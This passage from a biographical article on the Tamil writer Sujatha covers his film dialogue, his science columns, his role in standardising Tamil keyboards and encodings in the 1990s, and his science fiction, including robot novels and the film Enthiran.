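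He first wrote film dialogue for *Ninaithale Inikkum* (1979), and he also supplied its story. He wrote both story and dialogue again for *Vikram* (1986), starring Kamal Haasan. From 1992, the year before he retired from BEL, most of his films credit him with dialogue alone. They include *Roja* (1992), directed by Mani Ratnam, and four by Shankar, a director of expensive popular films: *Indian* (1996), *Mudhalvan* (1999), *Boys* (2003) and *Sivaji* (2007). Tamil Wiki puts his total at thirty films. He also wrote a guide to screenwriting, *Thiraikkathai Ezhuthuvathu Eppadi*.

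A dialogue writer deserves only limited credit or blame for a film. Rediff singles out for praise the scenes in *Mudhalvan* between Arjun, who plays a television journalist, and Raghuvaran, who plays a chief minister. These scenes depend heavily on dialogue, so Sujatha deserves much of the praise. Many people were also offended by the sexual innuendo that filled his dialogue for *Boys*, a light-hearted film about young people. His share of the blame for *Sivaji* is less clear, because *The loss of a stylist* condemns the whole film as tasteless without saying whether the script was at fault. The tribute calls his film work "negligible and weak" compared with his books.

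He was also a producer for a time. He founded Media Dreams with an entrepreneur known as "Pentafour" Chandrasekaran. The company made *Bharathi* (2000), a biography of the poet Subramania Bharati, and three films released in 2001: *Nila Kaalam*, *Little John* and *Pandavar Bhoomi*. This connection probably explains why VASVIK's list of prizewinners places him at Pentamedia.

### Prizes and critics

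The Tamil Nadu government gave Sujatha its Kalaimamani award for services to the arts. Tamil Nadu Cinema Kalaimandram, a film association, named him best writer in 1999, and the Mylapore Academy honoured his television serial *Mahan Ramanujar*, about the medieval Vaishnava philosopher Ramanuja. He never won a major literary prize. The Sahitya Akademi, which gives India's best-known annual book awards, commissioned a study of him but did not give him its award. His publisher Uyirmmai now gives annual literary awards in his name.

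Critics who value him as a literary writer tend to prefer his less famous books. The novelist Jeyamohan finds literary quality in the plays and in the stories that portray middle-class life without fuss. Tamil Wiki takes much the same view, but Jeyamohan helped to found it, so its view is not really independent. *The loss of a stylist* also prefers the short stories. It argues that the crime novels entertained readers but, unlike those of Raymond Chandler and Georges Simenon, did not extend what crime fiction could do, and that his gentle humour and good nature kept him from becoming a satirist.

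His prose is arguably a greater contribution to Tamil fiction than his plots. Tamil Wiki considers it the most influential in modern Tamil after that of Bharati and Pudumaipithan, and says that serious novelists learned from it even though he had developed it for a mass audience. This praise is more convincing because Tamil Wiki is unenthusiastic about his detective novels.

*The loss of a stylist* suggests that his style may also have kept him from being better known outside Tamil, because so much of it is hard to translate. Readers disagree about how much *Nylon Rope*, the English version of his first serial, loses in translation. One thought the translator, Suganthy Krishnamachari, had kept the essence of the book. Another, Srividya Vijapure, found the plot too simple, regretted reading it in English and resolved to read Sujatha's other books in Tamil.

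## How did he explain science and computers to Tamil readers?

Sujatha explained science mainly in magazine columns, often by answering readers' questions. His science fiction brought robots and supercomputers into the weekly serials, where some readers first learned about computers. Tamil text typed on one computer was often unreadable on another, and in the 1990s he joined an effort to fix this.

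### Columns, a magazine and a website

He began writing columns in Delhi, probably in the mid-1960s or later, for the last page of the magazine *Kanaiyazhi*. According to Tamil Wiki, he tried several titles, including *Neerkumizhigal* ("Bubbles"), before he settled on *Kadaisipakkam* ("Last Page"). Visa Publications later collected the pieces. He was still writing for the magazine in 1995.

His science columns ran in more popular magazines. He wrote "Silicon Chip" for *Dinamani Kadhir* and answered readers' science questions in *Junior Vikatan*. The *Junior Vikatan* column was called *Yen Etharku Eppadi*, which Purple Pencil Project's *Exploring Science Fiction in Tamil* translates as "Why, What for, and How". Profiles rarely date either column, though "Silicon Chip" seems to have come first. Vikatan's publishing arm turned the answers into books.

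In his last years he wrote the essay column *Katradhum Petradhum* ("Things Learned and Things Gained") for *Ananda Vikatan*, which has been collected in four volumes. He also wrote short books on single subjects, including *Genome* and *Nanotechnology*. He explained old literature in much the same way, in a series of simple introductions to classics such as the *Purananuru*, an anthology of ancient Tamil poems.

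In 1993 he received a national award for making science familiar to the public through books, magazines and television. The fullest description is in *"Sujatha" Rangarajan*, a tribute K. Kalyanasundaram (2008) wrote two days after Sujatha's death. Kalyanasundaram, who knew him from 1995, chaired the International Forum for Information Technology in Tamil (INFITT). Both the tribute and Tamil Wiki name the awarding body as the National Council for Science and Technology. This is almost certainly the National Council for Science and Technology Communication, the government body that promotes popular science, but neither source quotes the award citation.

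Sujatha edited *Kumudam* for three years, probably between his retirement in 1993 and the spring of 1997. By then a state committee listed him only as a writer living in Chennai, and Maalan represented the magazine at a conference on Tamil computing. Sujatha later edited two online journals, Ambalam and Minnambalam. Kalyanasundaram considered him a pioneer of Tamil web portals and recalled that he wrote for Ambalam on many subjects, starting with a commentary on the Sangam poems, the oldest surviving Tamil literature.

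### How he told the story of Tamil software

In February 1995 Sujatha wrote an article for *Kanaiyazhi* about the early days of Tamil on computers. Kalyanasundaram translated part of it in *History of Tamil Computing and Tamil on Internet* (1997) and called his translation crude.

Sujatha begins his account of Tamil software in the 1970s, well before most of his readers could have seen a personal computer. A company trying to print a Hindi dictionary released a Tamil program as part of the same work and named it Thiruvalluvar, after the ancient poet. Sujatha says it never became popular, partly because of its high price. Smaller firms followed with text editors, among them Zenith in Auroville, near Pondicherry, and SRG in Bangalore.

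He then explains step by step what a text editor does. A person types Tamil into a personal computer, sees it on the screen, and can then lay it out in pages for printing. He adds that publishing houses and schools used these programs.

A reader who had never used a computer could follow all of this. Sujatha explains the software by describing its price and uses, and in the translated passage he leaves out how a computer stores a Tamil letter. The passage is a better example of how he introduced a new technology than of how he handled a difficult scientific idea. The translation is too rough to show whether he made any jokes.

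### Why one computer could not read another's Tamil

The main difficulty in Tamil computing at the time was storing letters. A computer stores each character as a number, and a font turns the numbers into shapes on the screen. For English, the ASCII standard set the number for each letter. Tamil had no such standard, so each software maker chose its own numbers. If one maker used 200 for *ka* and another used 200 for *mi*, text typed in the first font appeared as nonsense in the second.

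More than 30 of these schemes existed, according to a presentation published by the ITU (2006), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Someone reading several Tamil websites might need a different font for each.

People working on a standard Tamil font encoding also ran into the problem of missing fonts. In *tamil character set choice for a font encoding scheme*, an email to Sujatha signed "Kalyan", the sender apologises for an earlier message that showed his proposed standard character set in a font called Inaimathi. He had since realised that many members of the state's advisory committee might not have the font, so he sent the list again in Roman letters, which any terminal could show.

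Sujatha had a personal interest in how computers handled Tamil, because he typed his novels straight into a laptop in Tamil script. Kalyanasundaram thought he was one of the first Tamil writers to take up computing, in the early 1990s. In 1996 George Hart, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, brought leading Tamil writers together to persuade them that the language needed a standard font encoding. Sujatha attended and afterwards lobbied for a standard in Tamil Nadu.

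### The state committee

After Pondicherry University proposed developing a "Tamil Computer", the Tamil Nadu government set up a five-member committee on the subject. *Selection and Standardization of Tamil Keyboard Layouts* (Kuppuswami and Venkatesan, 1997) lists "S. Rangarajan (Sujatha)" as a member. The others were the chair, M. Anandakrishnan; two computer scientists; and Naa Govindasamy, a Tamil computing pioneer from Singapore. The committee had to consider the character set, encoding, technical words and keyboard, and started with the keyboard.

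Members collected more than fifteen keyboard layouts and compared them using Tamil texts from different periods. They counted the keystrokes each layout needed, checked whether the most common letters fell under the strongest fingers, and measured how often typing alternated between hands. Phonetic layouts, in which the typist enters a consonant and then a vowel, came first in all three tests.

Even so, the Tamil Nadu Standardization Committee's *Standardization of Tamil Keyboard Layouts* (1997) recommended three official layouts: the phonetic one for future use, a second for people trained on Tamil typewriters, and a third for people used to English keyboards. This was considerate towards existing typists, but it would still have left users with different habits.

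An international meeting in Singapore considered the committee's work on 17 and 18 May 1997. Sujatha gave a paper there called "Tamil and Computer". According to Tamilnation's *International Symposium for Tamil Information Processing and Resources on the Internet*, he also led the eleven-member panel in a two-hour discussion of keyboards, encodings and websites. Kalyanasundaram, a panel member who stayed in the same hotel, remembered long conversations with him.

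### His case for a Tamil standard

That September Jeroen Hellingman, who worked for Ericsson in the Netherlands, asked why Tamil Nadu wanted its own standard. India already had ISCII, which covered Tamil and the country's other main scripts. Hellingman suspected that the state wanted to number *glyphs*, the shapes that appear on the page, whereas ISCII numbered *characters*, the underlying letters. He thought numbering glyphs would help font makers, but that characters were easier for all other software.

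In Tamil script, the signs for some vowels stand to the left of the consonant, although the reader pronounces them after it. A glyph encoding can store the pieces in the order they appear on the page. Words are easier to search or sort in a character encoding, which stores the consonant first and leaves the display software to arrange the shapes.

In *Indian scripts and Unicode*, Sujatha (1997) replied on 12 September that the state wanted to coordinate with the work in Delhi, reach a workable standard quickly, and protect the interests of Tamils in India and abroad. He wrote that ISCII took an approach based on Sanskrit or Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, that "may not fit well with Tamil". He did not explain why, though one difference is that Tamil has far fewer consonants.

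He replied cautiously that the committee was still looking closely at ISCII, was working only on the keyboard for now, and hoped to settle the rest before a conference in Chennai the following year. He did not answer Hellingman's point about glyphs and characters.

### Tamilnet99

The Chennai conference, Tamilnet99, eventually took place on 7 and 8 February 1999. Rediff reported that it brought together more than 100 Tamil software experts. Developers and users then tested the draft standards for 100 days, and the state announced the results on 13 June.

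The new keyboard was much simpler than its predecessors. Tamil has 31 basic letters, made up of 12 vowels, 18 consonants and a special character. Each consonant also combines with each vowel, adding 216 letters for a total of 247. *Laudable Lingual Mission Launched* (Senthilnathan, 1999) explains how 31 keys could produce them all. To write *ki*, the typist presses *ka* and then *i*. The *i* key gives the full vowel at the start of a word, but adds the vowel sign after a consonant.

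The software also added many of the dots that Tamil writers place over a consonant with no vowel after it. When somebody typed the same consonant twice, as in *kka*, the software dotted the first one. This saved a lot of typing, because the dot was the most frequently typed mark in Tamil.

The conference agreed on two encoding schemes, each of which had to fit into a table of 256 numbers. The bilingual scheme, TAB, kept the English letters where they were and put Tamil in the upper part of the table, so that people could use both languages in an email. The monolingual scheme, TAM, omitted the English letters to make room for more ready-made Tamil shapes, which looked better in print.

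Kalyanasundaram describes Sujatha as a key member of the state task force and says he contributed to these standards. But the technical ideas that can be traced came from other people. Senthilnathan credits the vowel keys to Govindasamy and the automatic dots to a Professor Krishnamurthy of Anna University. INFITT's *Prof M A's contributions to Tamil Computing* credits the layout to M. Ponnavaiko, with small changes by the conference. Sujatha probably contributed mainly as a persuader and chairman. He was famous in Tamil Nadu and understood the engineering, which must have helped when the group needed the government to act.

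Both Windows and Apple's Mac system now include the keyboard, but the encodings did not last as well. By 2001 another scheme, TSCII, was in use alongside TAB. INFITT's *Tamil Internet 2001* (2001) recommended both but urged developers to move to Unicode, the international standard that gives every script its own numbers. The Government of Tamil Nadu later moved to Unicode. Unicode encodes characters, as Hellingman had preferred, and its Tamil section followed ISCII, the standard Sujatha had doubted.

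### Tamil words for computing

Committees did much of the work of coining Tamil computing terms, though profiles often credit Sujatha with the words for terms such as "file", "password" and "directory". He was in a position to influence them, since the 1997 committee's remit included technical words. Careers360's *What is “cache setting” in Tamil?* describes a centre that published an English–Tamil dictionary of computer science in 2000. Computer scientists supplied the terms, and language experts checked the proposed translations. In 2001, INFITT recommended its own list of about 250 terms.

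Purple Pencil Project credits Sujatha with making the English terms "robot" and "silicon chip" everyday words in Tamil. Popularising such words is a more plausible achievement for a magazine writer than inventing an official vocabulary. Without a dated column showing his first use of a word, it is hard to tell whether he coined it or helped to spread it.

### Jeeno, the robot dog

Sujatha wrote science fiction long before he worked on fonts. His first science fiction novel, *Sorga Theevu* ("Heaven Island"), dates from the early 1970s. In it, kidnappers take a computer scientist called Iyengar to an island where a supercomputer uses a drug to keep people free of emotion. They want him to repair the machine, but he joins a revolt to destroy it.

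*En Iniya Iyanthira* ("My Dear Machine"), a 1980s serial, became much better known. Purple Pencil Project says it ran in *Ananda Vikatan*, though others say *Dinamani Kadhir*. It is set in 2021 in an India ruled by a dictator called Jeeva. His government kills people when they reach a fixed age and decides who may have children. Robots enforce the rules, and a central computer keeps a numbered record of every citizen.

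The story starts when Nila receives permission to have a son. The government then assigns part of her home to a stranger, Ravi, and his talking robot dog, Jeeno. Her husband, Sibi, goes out to question the decision and does not return. When Nila looks up his number, the computer has no record that he ever existed. Jeeno gradually starts to think for itself and tells Nila what to do next.

In the 1987 sequel, *Meendum Jeano* ("Jeeno Again"), Ravi and a friend have taken power. They rule secretly behind a hologram of the old dictator and make Nila queen in name only. Jeeno educates itself by reading books, discovers what they are doing and tries to help Nila, so the two rulers ban robot pets.

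In these novels, the central computer, the robots and the hologram serve whoever controls the state, while Jeeno, the robot dog, learns, forms its own judgements and helps somebody with no power. DT Next quotes a reader, Nithya Nathan, who remembered Jeeno as part of the "new world" Sujatha had opened up. She said Sujatha had also inspired her husband to study computer science when few people knew about the subject.

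### *Enthiran*

Sujatha's last film was *Enthiran* ("Robot"), directed by Shankar. Shankar first announced the project in the early 2000s, with Kamal Haasan in the lead and Sujatha's own company, Media Dreams, as producer, but it fell through. Filming began on 15 February 2008, with Rajinikanth in the lead, and Sujatha died twelve days later. Madhan Karky took over the dialogue. The film came out in October 2010 and credits Sujatha, Karky and Shankar for the dialogue, so it is hard to tell which lines are Sujatha's.

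In the film, a scientist builds a humanoid robot, Chitti, for the Indian army. After the army's evaluators reject Chitti as dangerous, the scientist teaches it human emotions. Chitti delivers a baby safely but falls in love with the scientist's girlfriend. A rival installs a chip that removes its moral restraints, and Chitti kills people and builds an army of copies. The scientist removes the chip, and a court orders Chitti to be dismantled. Years later, a child in a museum asks why the robot was taken out of service, and its head answers that it started to think.

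*Enthiran* is not an adaptation of Sujatha's novel *En Iniya Iyanthira*, though the novel may have suggested the general idea. Purple Pencil Project says that the novel inspired the film, and both have a machine that develops feelings. But the film has no dictatorship or missing husband, its robot is nothing like a pet dog, and Shankar wrote the story.

The film is also poor evidence of what Sujatha thought about artificial intelligence, since another man devised its plot. The novels are his own, but the loyal robot dog in them doesn't show that he expected one to exist. When he wrote about computers in his own name, in the 1995 article and the 1997 email, he discussed practical matters such as the price of software and a standard that would suit Tamils everywhere.

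### Was it really science fiction?

According to Tamil Wiki, Sujatha's stories were called science fiction mainly because he put technology into mysteries. It argues that, unlike the best science fiction elsewhere, they were not based on scientific principles and did not use scientific ideas to explore fundamental questions about life. It still calls them important because they pioneered the genre in Tamil.

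The criticism applies to some of his work more than the rest. *Kolaiyuthir Kalam* would still be a ghost story without its possible holograms. *En Iniya Iyanthira* is also a mystery, but the technology matters more to its plot. Sibi, the missing husband, can disappear so completely because the state has handed its records to a computer, and anyone who controls the computer can delete a person. Sujatha makes a serious point about power here, though he does not explain how the machine works.

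Purple Pencil Project defends him differently. It calls his stories "soft" science fiction, more interested in people's feelings than in technical detail, and says that even those about time travel and nuclear war ended with questions about emotion and love. If so, he was asking about life after all, but answering most of those questions with love sounds more like a popular magazine story than a deep use of science.

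Sujatha did not claim to have written the first science fiction in Tamil. In an online chat described in *Sujatha and Science Fiction* (2004), a blogger suggested a poem by Subramania Bharati as one of the earliest examples. Sujatha instead named two stories, Kalki's *Mohini Theevu* and Pudumaipithan's *Kadavulum Kandasamy Pillaiyum* ("God and Kandasamy Pillai"). The blogger agreed that others had come first, but said that Sujatha had made science fiction a genre in Tamil decades later. This is fairer than calling him the inventor of Tamil science fiction, because he kept writing it for a mass readership and younger writers such as Tamilmagan followed him.
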